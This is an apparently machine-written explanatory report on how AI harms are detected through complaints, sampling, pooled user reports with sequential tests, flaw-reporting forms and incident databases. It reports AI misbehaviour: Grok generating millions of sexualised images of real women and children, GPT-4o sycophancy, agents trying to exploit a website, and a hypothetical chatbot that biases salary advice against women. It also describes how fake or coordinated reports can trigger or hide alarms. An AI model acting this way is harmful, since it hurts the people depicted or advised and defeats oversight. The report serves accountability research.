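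The reporting rate for drug side effects is too high an estimate for hidden AI harms such as a skewed ranking. A patient knows when she took a pill, can see the rash, and has a doctor who can look up the known side effects, while a tenant whom software ranks last sees only a rejection. People may not suspect that software was involved. In the Ada Lovelace Institute survey, only 24% had heard of AI that assesses whether someone will repay a loan, and 18% had heard of AI that assesses eligibility for benefits. The reporting rate for errors in such systems could be close to zero, and a survey of applicants would not reveal it.

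A one-click button takes less effort than a drug safety form, so it should raise the reporting rate for faults that users can see. Instagram's 1% suggests that making reporting easier helps little when the harm is mild or the user expects no help. The gap between that figure and the 35% for deepfake nudes is probably due more to severity than to the button's design.

No single multiplier can turn a count of AI complaints into an estimate of harm, because at the rates in the table, 100 reports could represent anywhere from fewer than 300 cases to 10,000. A company could narrow that range for visible harms by asking a random sample of its own users what went wrong in the past week and whether they reported it, much as Instagram did.

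## Three cases where enforcement waited for complaints

Low reporting rates matter most where a regulator or company waits for reports before it acts. New York City has enforced its law on hiring software mainly in response to complaints. Meta decided in 2025 to wait for user reports before acting on milder violations of its content rules. Under the US Take It Down Act, a platform's duty to remove an intimate image begins when somebody asks. All three work only if people know about the harm, reports reach the right office and somebody there acts on them, but the weak point differs in each case.

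### New York City's law on hiring tools

New York City's Local Law 144 prohibits employers from using an automated tool to assess candidates for jobs or promotions unless an independent auditor has checked the tool for bias within the past year. The auditor compares how often the tool selects people, or how highly it scores them, by sex and by race or ethnicity. The employer must publish a summary of the results and tell candidates who live in the city about the tool ten business days before using it. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) has enforced the law since July 2023, with penalties of up to $1,500 per violation per day, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026).

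A rejected applicant would struggle to write a good complaint. The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's FAQ, *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), asks complainants for details of the job, the name and type of the tool, any notice they received and an explanation of the suspected violation. But employers only have to tell candidates that they use such a tool and which qualifications or characteristics it assesses, so even someone who read the notice carefully might not know the tool's name. Employers may also post the notice on their website's careers page without linking it to a particular job, and someone who applied through a job board may never open that page.

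An applicant who finds no notice can't tell from this whether the employer uses no software, uses software that the law does not cover, or is breaking the law. As DLA Piper explains, the law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including a human's. To know whether a notice was required, the applicant would need to know how the employer made its decision.

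A complaint to the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection can concern only the employer's paperwork. The department's *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)* says people can report a missing bias audit, summary or notice. The department passes claims of discrimination to the city's Commission on Human Rights. Local Law 144 also does not require an employer to act on a poor bias audit result, although other laws against discrimination still apply.

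DCWP received two complaints about hiring tools in the law's first two years, according to RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026). Vilda Vera Mayuga, the commissioner at the time, mentioned the low number to the City Council and said the department would continue its "education-first approach" (*Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga*, 2025). She also said that her staff were not experts in AI or discrimination, and that the previous administration had given them no new resources to make up for this.

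### The Comptroller's audit and the city's response

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of DCWP's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025. Auditors had posed as complainants and called 311, the city's information line. RiskTemplate reports that operators sent only three of the 12 calls to the right agency, sent eight to the state labour department and told one caller to complain to the employer. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the city's system did not record most of the test calls as complaints about hiring tools.

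Lost calls probably explain little of the low number of complaints, though. If the two genuine complaints had come by phone, and each call had the same 25% chance of arriving, about eight people would have tried to complain (2 / 0.25). That percentage is a rough estimate from only twelve calls, and the true figure could plausibly be as low as 5%. Even then, only about 40 people would have tried in two years, in a city of more than eight million. Most applicants whom these tools assessed probably never thought of calling.

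The auditors also repeated DCWP's compliance check of 32 companies, all of which had published bias audits. DCWP had found one problem, while the auditors found at least 17 potential violations without needing any applicant to notice them. Timko and Schmidt say these concerned the quality of the bias audits, the independence of the bias auditors, the data and methods, and the public posting of results.

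Nobody has confirmed that all 17 broke the law, and some may have done so only under a stricter reading of the rules. But the sample probably made compliance look better than it was, because an employer that ignored the law and published nothing could not have been among the 32.

DCWP replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance, and that limited resources justified relying mainly on complaints. But it had received two complaints and found one problem in 32 companies, so it was unlikely to come across such evidence. DCWP agreed to adopt ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. Its promises included clearer filing instructions, staff training, better tracking of complaints and checks on whether employers renew their bias audits each year.

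It declined to research why so few people complain, to set up ways to find violations without waiting for complaints, or to fully investigate the potential violations the auditors had identified. The promised changes should therefore do much more for the few people who already complain than for the many who do not.

The department has had more aggressive leadership since January 2026, when Sam Levine, who had run consumer protection at the FTC, became commissioner under Mayor Zohran Mamdani. His AI strategy emphasises enforcing existing laws, according to The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections*. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that the department has gained money, staff and a division for research and analytics. It also advises companies to list the automated hiring tools they use. The City Council's *Local Law 25 of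 2026* orders a study of how such tools affect employees.

The new approach was slower to reach hiring tools than other areas. Gibson Dunn's *New York City DCWP Adopts Aggressive Enforcement Posture Under New Leadership* (2026), published in April, describes cases against delivery platforms and employment agencies but none under Local Law 144. The delivery cases show that DCWP can enforce a law without waiting for complaints. It uses monthly reports from companies and its own monitoring systems to look for violations of its pay rules for delivery workers. A similar scheme for hiring tools could require employers to file their bias audits every year, so the city would notice when one was missing.

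In Washington Legal Foundation's *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (2026), lawyers who advise employers similarly warn them not to assume that little enforcement means low risk, because structured reviews can often detect violations that individual complaints would not.

### Meta's shift to user reports

New York relied on complaints partly because it lacked staff and expertise. Meta, by contrast, already had software that searched Facebook and Instagram for rule-breaking posts, and chose to use it less. On 7 January 2025 its global affairs chief, Joel Kaplan, announced that Meta would focus its automated searches on illegal content and severe violations, such as terrorism, child sexual exploitation, drugs, fraud and scams. For less severe violations, it would wait for someone to report a post. It would also require a higher level of confidence before its software removed anything.

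Kaplan's main reason was that Meta was removing too many harmless posts. He estimated that one or two in ten removals might be mistakes. This is a serious argument, because an automated system that wrongly deletes someone's post is also an AI system harming a person. In May 2025 Meta reported that mistakes in the United States had fallen by about half from the last quarter of 2024 to the first quarter of 2025.

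Meta's newest figures also look good. In *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026), which covers the end of 2025, the company says it wrongly removed less than 0.1% of the content people produced. The rate was steady except for a very brief period when a software bug more than doubled the number of false positives.

These numbers are hard to compare because each measures something different. Kaplan reported mistakes as a share of removals, the May figure was a change in mistakes in one country, and the newest is a share of everything people posted. At the time of Kaplan's announcement, Meta was removing less than 1% of daily content. If 10% to 20% of those removals were wrong, mistakes already amounted to less than 0.1% to 0.2% of content. The newest figure could therefore represent a large improvement or almost none.

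Meta's estimates of precision, the share of removals that are correct, make a better comparison. For the third quarter of 2025, it reported more than 90% on Facebook and more than 87% on Instagram. By those estimates, up to 10% of removals on Facebook and 13% on Instagram were wrong, which is towards the better end of Kaplan's range. A company can also halve its mistakes without improving precision by removing half as many posts.

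Any harm from the change should appear in prevalence, the share of views that go to rule-breaking content. Meta estimates it by having reviewers label a sample of what people saw. On Facebook, between late 2024 and early 2025, the prevalence of bullying and harassment rose from 0.06–0.07% to 0.07–0.08%, and that of violent and graphic content rose from 0.06–0.07% to about 0.09%. Meta attributed the rise in violent and graphic content partly to its work on reducing mistakes. The prevalence of that content reached 0.19–0.20% by the third quarter of 2025, then fell to 0.15–0.16% in the fourth.

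Meta attributes that last drop to adjustments in its proactive detection technology, software that looks for violations without waiting for a report. This explanation supports the case for proactive detection, but Meta gives no comparison that would separate the effect of the adjustments from other causes.

The share of Facebook's bullying and harassment removals that came from automated detection fell by about 12 percentage points in early 2025, according to Wired's analysis of Meta's data. Meta continued to search for scams, and says it removed 159 million scam advertisements in 2025, 92% of them before anyone reported them. Like Meta's earlier bullying statistics, that percentage doesn't account for what the company missed.

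The rise in prevalence cannot all be attributed to the new reliance on user reports. Meta relaxed its rules on hateful conduct on the same day, so some posts stopped counting as violations. It later changed how it trained reviewers, which affects how they label the samples. Meta says this training change is why the measured prevalence of nudity on Instagram rose from 0.06–0.07% to 0.09–0.11% in the last quarter of 2025. Similar changes may account for part of the rise in violent content on Facebook.

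Changes to rules and enforcement can hide each other's effects. Suppose, with invented figures, that 70 of every 100,000 views are of rule-breaking posts. The company then allows posts that account for 20 of those views, and weaker enforcement adds 15 views of posts that remain banned. Measured prevalence falls from 70 to 65, but under the old rules it would have risen to 85. Meta could separate the two effects by having reviewers label the same sample under both sets of rules, or by introducing the changes in different countries at different times. It plans to use AI to measure prevalence in future reports, which will create another break in the data unless it runs the old and new methods side by side for a while.

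People whose posts Meta removes usually receive a message and can appeal. The target of an abusive post in a closed group may never see it, and the members who do may agree with it. By removing less on its own initiative, Meta may have reduced wrongful removals, which lead to complaints, while leaving up more abusive posts, which often do not.

### The Take It Down Act

The Take It Down Act, which became law in 2025, makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including images made with AI. Since 19 May 2026, websites, apps and other services that host users' content have also had to let people request the removal of such images, and to take down the image and any known identical copies within 48 hours of a valid request. A company that fails to comply faces civil penalties of $53,088 per violation, according to Orrick's *Nonconsensual Intimate Images Online*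 (2026).

The Act handles reports much better than New York's hiring law. The person complaining does not have to work out how a company reached a decision. Reed Smith's *Covered platforms, are you ready to take it down* explains that one complaint is enough to establish a breach if it shows that someone made a valid request and that the image is still online. The FTC, which enforces these duties, can also visit a platform and check for the required notice itself.

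The agency prepared for complaints before the duties began. It wrote to major platforms on 11 May and opened a dedicated complaint site, National Law Review reports. The site also accepts complaints about platforms that have no removal process, according to the FTC (2026). Inside Privacy's *The Take It Down Act’s Notice and Removal Requirements Enter into Effect* quotes the agency as saying it will enforce the law "vigorously".

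All of this depends on the victim, or someone acting for her, finding the image, because a valid request must identify it and give the platform enough information to locate it. But a classmate can make a fake nude from a school photograph and share it in a private group. A stranger can post one without naming the victim, so a search for her name won't find it. The people who see the image may not know her, and those who do may be too embarrassed to tell her.

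AI also makes it easier to get around the rule on copies. The FTC advises platforms to use hashing, in which software computes a digital fingerprint of a removed image and blocks later uploads that match it. This works well against someone who uploads the same picture again, but a person with an image generator can make a new picture from the same photograph in seconds. Because the new picture is not an identical copy, the victim may have to find it and send another request.

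Measures against the tools themselves do not require victims to know they have been harmed. Meta says that between November 2025 and January 2026 it removed more than 344,000 advertisements for "nudify" apps, which turn ordinary photographs into fake nudes, and sent cease-and-desist letters to 46 companies. Those numbers do not measure how many images the apps produced.

### Counting Grok's images by sampling

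Such images can quickly outnumber any plausible volume of requests. In late December 2025, a few months before the platform duties took effect, users of the social network X began asking Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, to alter photographs of real women and children by undressing them, putting them in bikinis or placing them in sexual poses. Grok posted the results publicly on X, where outsiders could collect and count them. *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026) estimates that Grok made at least 1.8 million sexualised images of women over nine days.

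The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a British non-profit, made a broader estimate. It took a random sample of 20,000 from the 4.6 million images that Grok had generated on X between 29 December and 9 January. With the help of AI, it classed 12,995 of them as sexualised images of adults or children, as The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* reports. It then applied that share to the total:

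12,995 / 20,000 ≈ 65%, and 65% of 4.6 million ≈ 3 million

A random sample of that size has a margin of error of about 0.7 percentage points, or roughly 30,000 images either way. The Center's estimate of 23,000 sexualised images of children is less precise. It implies that the sample contained only about 100 such images, so chance alone could make the estimate some 20% too high or too low.

Classification is a greater source of doubt, because the result depends on what the software counted as sexualised and how accurately it estimated people's ages. It is also impossible to tell from a picture alone whether the person in it consented, or even exists. The 3 million is therefore an estimate of sexualised images, and the number that broke a law could be considerably lower. The number of victims is also different, since users could make many images of one woman.

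Even so, sampling gave a usable estimate within weeks, without any victim having to report anything. Removal requests could not have dealt with the problem that quickly. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* calculates a rate of about 190 images a minute. At that rate, if X had taken the full 48 hours the Act now allows for removing an image, Grok would have produced another 547,000 in the meantime.

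X restricted the feature on 14 January, but Engadget says the separate Grok app reportedly still undressed pictures of real people. Outsiders cannot sample images that an app shows only to the person who asked for them. The Take It Down Act's removal duty would also do little about these images, because it applies to images that users have shared on a platform.

A count made from a sample also doesn't help individual victims. It can persuade a company or regulator that there is a problem, but somebody still has to find each image and have it removed.

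### Different failures need different repairs

A simpler complaint form will achieve little if people do not know they have a complaint. New York could require employers to name the hiring tool in the rejection letter, which would give applicants the information the complaint form demands. Applicants still could not see other candidates' scores, so the city would also need to review bias audits itself. For fake intimate images, the most effective fix is to stop the generator from making them, because that protects people who would never have found out about the images.

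Lost reports are much easier to fix, and the repair is simple to test. If DCWP repeated the 12 phone calls that the Comptroller's auditors made and 11 arrived instead of three, the improvement would be very unlikely to be chance. The same test would suit the EU, where the right authority for a complaint about a chatbot depends on who built the underlying model. A few test complaints in each country would show how many reach the right authority and how long they take.

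When an organisation already has the information and does not act, it needs a deadline, a penalty or an outside body that checks its work. The Take It Down Act sets a deadline and a penalty for platforms that receive valid requests. In New York, the Comptroller provided the outside check but could only recommend changes, so DCWP was free to decline those that would have had it look for violations. X could discover what Grok was doing without complaints because the chatbot was posting the images on X's own service. A limit on what Grok would generate, set before the feature launched, would have required no reports.

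## Pooling user reports to find faults

User reports can expose a fault even when very few people send them, if someone analyses the reports together. In *Patient Safety Risks from AI Scribes*, Dai, Huang and colleagues (2025) studied comments from doctors in a large American hospital system who used an AI scribe, a program that listens to an appointment and drafts the clinical note. Over 16 months, 470 doctors used it for 50,123 appointments and commented on 467 of them (0.93%).

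The researchers set aside 77 comments unrelated to safety and sorted the other 390 by topic. The largest group, with 72 comments, concerned medication, including misspelled drug names, wrong dosages and vague instructions for tapering off a drug. Other doctors reported that the scribe had recorded conditions their patients did not have. Together, the 72 medication comments give the hospital a good reason to check the medication section of every note, whereas a single misspelled drug name would look like a slip.

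The comments cannot show how often the scribe made mistakes, because doctors can correct a note without reporting it, and 415 of the 470 doctors never commented. One doctor submitted 151 comments. A cluster of 67 comments about sleep medicine also seems to come from a single specialist, so it may reflect that doctor's habits more than a weakness of the scribe.

### Aggregated individual reporting

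Dai and colleagues call the general approach aggregated individual reporting and define it by three features:

- People report specific experiences with one particular system.
- An administrator pools the reports as they arrive and uses them to work out how the system behaves.
- Certain patterns in the pooled reports trigger action by the administrator.

The administrator can be the developer, a deployer such as the hospital, or an outside body such as a regulator or charity. A developer can fix the fault or ignore it. An outsider can't change the system and may know little beyond what the reports contain, but can take the findings to the press or court. Reports can come from anyone affected, so a scheme for ChatGPT could accept one from the mother in Utah who complained to the FTC about her son's conversations.

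A complaint desk tries to resolve each case individually. The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau passes complaints to the bank, which must respond. The customer may get a refund, but the process does not require anyone to check whether 500 similar complaints have the same cause. Academics have found worrying trends in these complaints, but Dai and colleagues knew of no enforcement or legislation that had come from analysing them together.

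In a bug bounty, a company pays outsiders who find and document faults. This suits faults that one person can prove with a single demonstration, such as a prompt that makes a chatbot reveal private data. Bounties don't suit a loan model that treats one group slightly worse than others, because nobody can prove that from a single rejection.

The main precedent for pooling is the Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System (VAERS), which two US health agencies run. Patients may report suspected side effects, and manufacturers and health professionals must report some. One case of heart inflammation after a vaccination proves little, since some people would have fallen ill anyway. Analysts therefore look for side effects reported unusually often for a particular vaccine, and then investigate those. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) cites VAERS in its case for collecting reports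 of adverse events involving AI.

Dai and colleagues found no scheme with all three features in mainstream use for AI. Before OpenAI withdrew its GPT-4o update, users informally pooled some reports through likes and reposts. Mozilla came closer to such a scheme in 2020 and 2021 with a browser extension that let people report YouTube videos they regretted watching. Mozilla found that YouTube's recommendations accounted for a disproportionate share of these videos and that people outside the English-speaking world had the worst experience. YouTube responded publicly but never disclosed whether it had changed its algorithm as a result.

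### Testing whether one group reports too often

A hospital can sort a few hundred comments by topic, but finding discrimination requires statistics. *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence* sets out a test for whether a system harms some groups more than others. It starts with the reference population, meaning everyone who could have reported, such as all applicants for a loan. The administrator chooses a factor β (beta), and the test raises an alarm once there is strong evidence that:

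group's share of reports > β × group's share of the reference population

Suppose that a group makes up 10% of a chatbot's users and files 10 of the first 40 reports. If all users were equally likely to report, the group would file four on average, and the chance of ten or more would be about 0.5%:

P(X ≥ 10) = Σ C(40, k) × 0.1^k × 0.9^(40−k), for k from 10 to 40, ≈ 0.005

The group may be suffering more harm than other users. But it may also suffer the same harm and be twice as likely to report it, in which case its expected share of reports would be:

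(0.10 × 2) / (0.10 × 2 + 0.90 × 1) ≈ 0.18

That is about seven reports out of 40, and the chance of ten or more is also about 18%, so the result is no longer surprising.

Collecting more reports can rule out some differences in willingness to report, but not all. If the group filed 100 of 400 reports, its members are unlikely to be merely twice as willing to report as other users, because that difference alone would produce so many reports less than 0.1% of the time. But a group three times as willing would file a quarter of all reports on average, however many arrived. A threefold difference is plausible, given that residents of some New York neighbourhoods report fallen trees three times as fast as residents of others.

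The method therefore requires an explicit assumption about reporting. For example, an administrator might assume that no group's ratio of reports to harms is more than 1.25 times the average. If a group then files at least 1.75 times its share of reports, it must suffer harm at at least 1.75 / 1.25 = 1.4 times the average rate. Because the reports cannot confirm the figure of 1.25, it has to come from another source, such as a survey that asks people both what went wrong and whether they reported it.

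#### Why repeated checks need a sequential test

The 0.5% figure also holds only if the administrator checks once, after exactly 40 reports. An administrator who wants to catch harm early will check much more often, and every check can raise a false alarm. A standard two-sided test with a 5% chance of a false alarm on one check has about a 19% chance over ten evenly spaced checks of the accumulating data. With unlimited checks, a false alarm becomes almost certain. A sequential test keeps the total chance of a false alarm below a chosen limit, however often the administrator checks.

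One version works like a betting game. A gambler starts with $1 and bets on whether the next report will come from the group. If the group's true share of reports is 10%, a fair bet could multiply the money by 1.9 when the report does come from the group and by 0.9 when it does not, because 0.1 × 1.9 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 1. Nobody can expect to get rich from fair bets. A theorem called Ville's inequality puts the chance of ever reaching $20 at no more than 1 in 20. After 10 reports from the group and 30 from other people, the gambler would have:

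1.9^10 × 0.9^30 ≈ $26

This is barely enough to raise an alarm at the 5% level. The evidence looks weaker than it did in the single check because the administrator can now check after every report. Watching many groups raises the threshold further. With 29 groups and a 10% limit on false alarms overall, the gambler would need 29 / 0.10 = $290. The full method also adjusts the size of the bet as reports arrive, based on earlier results.

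### Results on vaccine and mortgage data

COVID-19 vaccines raised the risk of myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart muscle, among young men. To see how quickly the test would have found this, *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence* replayed the actual VAERS reports of myocarditis in the order they arrived, dividing people into 29 groups by age and sex. With β set at 2, the betting test flagged men aged 18 to 29 after 61 reports, on 23 March 2021. Other versions and settings needed between 34 and 111 reports. The test flagged boys aged 12 to 17 in May or June, but many of them only became eligible for the vaccine in May.

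The test may have been faster than the studies that first identified the group, but it had an advantage because the researchers already knew to look for myocarditis. It also compares reports only with the number of people vaccinated, so it would flag a group that gets more myocarditis regardless of vaccination. Investigators would still need to know how many cases to expect without the vaccine.

Mortgage lending is a harder case and closer to the AI systems that score people. The researchers used 2019 data on about 183,000 applicants to three large American lenders, divided into 115 groups by race, sex and age. They defined harm as a rejection despite a healthy ratio of debt to income. No reports existed, so they simulated them. In the favourable simulation, 90% of rejected applicants with healthy finances reported, compared with 10% of those who were struggling. In the unfavourable one,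 those figures were reversed.

With β at 1.2, the betting test raised its first alarm after an average of 638 reports in the favourable simulation and 403 in the unfavourable one. In both, the first group it flagged suffered the harm at about 1.7 times the average rate. In one unfavourable setting, a faster, less cautious version of the test first flagged groups that suffered the harm at only 1.05 times the average rate. Misleading reports thus led to earlier alarms about groups that had suffered less. The betting test also needed more reports at higher thresholds, between about 4,600 and 16,400 with β at 1.8.

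Applicants in this scheme only have to report a rejection, not recognise discrimination. The administrator makes the comparison that no applicant could make alone. In principle, this could help women if an imagined hiring model rejected 55% of them and 50% of equally qualified men. If half of all applicants are women and both sexes are equally likely to report a rejection, women will file 52.4% of the reports. An administrator would need about 3,500 reports for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. But if women were just 10% more likely than men to report a rejection, a fair model would produce the same 52.4%. Pooled reports are therefore better at finding large gaps than small ones, for which an investigator needs the employer's full records.

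Outsiders would also have difficulty establishing the reference population. The vaccine study could use government data on who had been vaccinated. A charity collecting reports about a chatbot would struggle to find out what share of the chatbot's users are over 65 or write in dialect, and the company itself may not know.

### False and coordinated reports

People can also send false reports, and a test that works with few reports is easy to manipulate. Suppose the group in the example has filed 4 of 34 reports, which is close to its 10% share of users. Six fake reports in its name would produce the 10 out of 40 that looked suspicious. A company could also hide a real fault by adding 60 fake reports from people outside the group, which would turn 10 out of 40 into 10 out of 100, exactly the group's share.

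Dai and colleagues compare the danger to review bombing, in which a crowd floods a product with hostile reviews. A higher β gives some protection. In the vaccine study, a β of 2 allowed for unharmed members of a group filing reports at up to twice the whole population's average reporting rate. This can allow for honest mistakes, but the organiser of a campaign can keep sending reports until they cross any threshold. Coordinated reports also violate the test's assumption that reports are independent.

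An administrator can make cheating harder by tying each report to a real account or transaction, counting people instead of messages, and investigating a random sample of reports. Counting people would also have reduced the influence of the sleep specialist in the hospital. But requiring proof of identity may deter the people who most need to report, such as victims of abuse who fear retaliation. An alarm is safest when it is used to start an investigation, as with VAERS, because a false alarm then wastes some time but does not punish an innocent company. It is hard to predict how common fake reports about AI would be until somebody runs a large reporting scheme.

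### What users found that experts had missed

Users sometimes organise the pooling themselves. *Everyday Algorithm Auditing* (Shen, DeVos and colleagues, 2021) collects 15 cases in which people noticed a suspicious result during ordinary use of a system and drew attention to it or investigated further. In September 2020, for example, a Twitter user posted a picture of himself beside a Black colleague, and the site's automatic cropping showed only him. He swapped their positions and got the same result. Others tried pictures of Barack Obama and Mitch McConnell, and the crop showed McConnell every time, even after they swapped the men's ties to test whether a red tie explained the result.

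Twitter said it had tested its cropping software for bias before using it. After the users' experiments, it promised to rely less on the algorithm and give people more control over crops. Shen and colleagues also describe a product team that spent months removing gender and racial bias from an image captioning system. The team learned only after release that the system labelled mosques and synagogues as churches. In another case, a Persian speaker noticed that Google Translate turned condolences to people of certain countries into congratulations. Developers could have tested for either fault only if they had thought of it first, but a worshipper or a Persian speaker might see it at once.

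How much attention a suspicion gets is a poor guide to whether it is true. In 2019 the same Twitter software cropped the heads off two women in a picture but kept those of two men, and hardly anyone joined the discussion. Some business owners believed that Yelp hid good reviews of companies that refused to advertise. They generated years of publicity and hundreds of lawsuits but never proved it. Booking.com customers were right that the site's lowest possible hotel score was 2.5 out of 10, but they received little publicity. The 15 cases came from searches of news and social media, so we cannot use them to estimate how often users' investigations succeed.

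*Participation and Division of Labor in User-Driven Algorithm Audits* (Kingsley, 2023) summarises a study of four such audits. In three of them, most participants sent only one tweet, yet the system's operator or a public authority then examined the system. One concerned complaints that the Apple Card gave women less credit than men. New York's financial regulator investigated and reported in 2021 that it had found no unlawful discrimination. The complaints were still useful because they prompted someone with access to the lending records to check.

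The fourth case was Portrait AI, an app that turned selfies into old-fashioned portraits. A few users objected that it changed people's race, but most who shared their portraits said nothing about bias, even though they could see such a change in a picture of their own face. Kingsley suggests they may not have thought of bias because no celebrity or news outlet had raised the issue.

Better tools may help. *MonitrLLM* (2026) cites work by Lam and others in which people without technical training led large audits, using software that helped them form hypotheses and collect evidence.

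Researchers can also search public posts without asking anyone to file a report. Dai, Garcia and colleagues (2026), in *Three Years of r/ChatGPT*, analysed 137,154 posts from a Reddit forum about ChatGPT. They replayed the posts in order through a sequential monitoring system, which detected a rise in posts about emotional engagement with ChatGPT by October 2024. The public debate about GPT-4o's sycophancy began about six months later.

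The system detected a change in what people discussed, which doesn't necessarily indicate harm. Of the posts about using ChatGPT for therapy, 20% also described a positive effect on the user's life. Reddit users are also disproportionately young, male, white and educated. Software can detect a harm only after affected people choose to disclose it, as *Move Fast and Mend Things* (2026) acknowledges about its own system for sorting such posts.

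### Channels for reporting flaws

Someone who can demonstrate a serious fault may not need reports from other users, but does need to know where to send the evidence. Stanford HAI's *A Framework to Report AI's Flaws* (2025) describes a proposal by Shayne Longpre, Ruth Appel and others for a standard report form and legal protection for good-faith testers of AI systems, who currently risk lawsuits and account bans. The proposal also includes a Disclosure Coordination Center to share reports across the industry, because models built or trained in similar ways often share flaws.

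*FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu et al., 2026) surveyed 12 reporting channels run by AI developers, security organisations and incident databases. Only three allowed anonymous reports. The forms had between 7 and 53 fields, but to identify the model, most asked only for its name, when a developer also needs to know the version and how the person was using it. The paper found little evidence that developers passed reports to competitors whose models might have the same flaw. Many AI researchers did not know that OpenAI's and Anthropic's channels existed, so ordinary users are unlikely to find them.

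Longpre and colleagues responded by building an open-source reporting form, also called FLARE-AI. The person reporting a flaw first states whether it has already caused harm, whether someone could exploit it maliciously, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. If it involves such material, the form stops the report and directs the person to the proper authorities, because even possessing or submitting such evidence may be illegal. Other reports require only six fields, with optional fields for more detail. The person can then send the same report to several developers, security agencies and databases at once.

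The FLARE-AI form should save time for a researcher who finds a flaw in five companies' models. Security researchers tried early versions and suggested improvements, but Longpre and colleagues have not yet measured whether the form leads to more reports. FLARE-AI does not file reports with regulators such as the EU's AI Office or store them centrally, so it is up to the organisations that receive the reports to pool them.

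### Faults that nobody notices

Pooling works well when many people see a problem and few report it. In the earlier invented example, the 50 reports of the easily noticed harm may be enough to reveal a pattern, but the two or three reports of the harm that is harder to notice are too few. If ten times as many people had suffered the second harm, it would have produced about 25 reports, so a large system can partly make up for poor detection.

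Pooling reports does not reveal faults that no user notices. If a chatbot suggests slightly lower salary demands to women, the administrator will receive no reports about it, however many people use it. The mortgage scheme avoided this problem because applicants knew they had been rejected, even if they could not tell that the rejection was unfair. A user who receives a low salary suggestion sees no sign of a problem, and users may even give a flattering answer a thumbs-up. To find these faults, somebody has to examine the answers without waiting for a complaint, for instance by asking the chatbot the same salary question as a man and as a woman.

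## What incident databases record and miss

Because incident databases draw mostly on news reports, they can include harms that nobody reported to a company or regulator. The best-known databases are the AI Incident Database, the OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor and the AIAAIC Repository, which covers "AI, Algorithmic and Automation Incidents and Controversies".

### How the three databases find and count cases

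Volunteers supply most of the AI Incident Database's material. When Mengesha and colleagues examined it in 2026, 123 named contributors had sent 4,932 of its 5,866 submissions. Most contributors came across an article about an incident and submitted it. An editor then decides whether the article describes a new event or one already listed, so fifty articles about one crash should add only one incident.

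The *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) tells editors to ask whether the harm would probably have happened in much the same way without the AI system. Editors also accept near misses if something outside the system prevented the harm, such as a bank employee who stops a customer from paying a voice-cloning scammer. They usually leave out a chatbot's wrong answer if nobody relied on it, so the nurse who ignored a dangerous dose would be a borderline case. Editors record allegations without deciding whether they are true, which is why so many incident titles contain the word "reportedly".

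In mid-November 2026, the highest incident number on the AI Incident Database's front page was 1828. The database probably holds slightly fewer incidents than that, because editors retire some numbers when they merge duplicates.

The OECD's monitor is larger and almost entirely automated. According to *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, a news service called Event Registry processes more than 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same event. Language models then sort about 1,000 AI-related events a day into incidents, hazards and unrelated stories. They also classify each article separately, and the event takes the majority label, so an "incident" becomes a hazard if two of its three articles describe only a possible harm. Another model compares each new entry with the ten most similar ones to catch duplicates. The OECD does not verify the news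 reports.

In November 2026 the OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* listed about 18,935 incidents and hazards. Many have harmed no one so far. On one day that month, the new hazards included a forecast that Germany could lose 800,000 jobs over 15 years and Microsoft's lobbying against a proposed ban on Chinese data-centre components.

The AIAAIC Repository began in June 2019 as a private project on the reputational risks of AI and is now an independent public resource, according to the OECD's *AIAAIC Repository*. Anyone can submit a case. AIAAIC is particularly interested in demonstrable harm and in cases where secrecy contributed to a backlash, according to its submission form, *Report an AI, algorithmic or automation incident or controversy*. An undated description that beSpacific reposted puts the repository at more than 1,000 entries, and it has probably grown since. Sidhu and colleagues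 quote its definition of an incident as "a sudden known or unknown event that becomes public". Read literally, this excludes harms that build up slowly or never come to light, although the repository also lists broader issues and controversies.

### Somebody still has to notice

All three databases are compiled from reports of harm, so an editor or language model can find a case only after it has passed through the reporting stages. Most entries begin with a victim, a journalist or someone bringing a lawsuit. Sidhu and colleagues write that companies may be unable to detect incidents whose effects are spread thinly, and that finding these depends on affected people coming forward.

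News coverage also affects which cases enter the databases. Mengesha and colleagues judge that a case is most likely to be included if it is sudden, dramatic, new and clearly due to AI, and if the victim speaks English and has the resources to attract attention. The AI Incident Database added 148 incidents between May and July 2026, of which 27 are scams and impersonations and 25 are political influence operations (*AI Incident Roundup*, Atherton, 2026). Only five concern jobs, prices or profiling, including an allegation that software from Eightfold AI secretly scored job applicants.

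Entries also depend on where editors look. At least 15 of the 148 new incidents, about a tenth, come from Kosovo, which has fewer than two million people. Atherton had noticed reports of AI-generated videos around an election there and searched back through the local press. A similar search in other small countries would probably find many cases that the international press has missed, so the new entries probably overstate Kosovo's share of the world's AI incidents. Atherton warns readers not to treat such clusters as measures of frequency.

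Some organisations now publish their own accounts of incidents, which makes the databases less dependent on journalists. In November 2026 the AI Incident Database's front page included notices from the Japanese city of Toyooka, about a self-driving bus that hit a stone wall, and from Weill Cornell Medicine, about unauthorised use of patient data. The research group Epoch AI described how another organisation's AI agents had tried to exploit its website. But these organisations all knew that a particular event had taken place, and they could not have reported a small bias that they had not measured.

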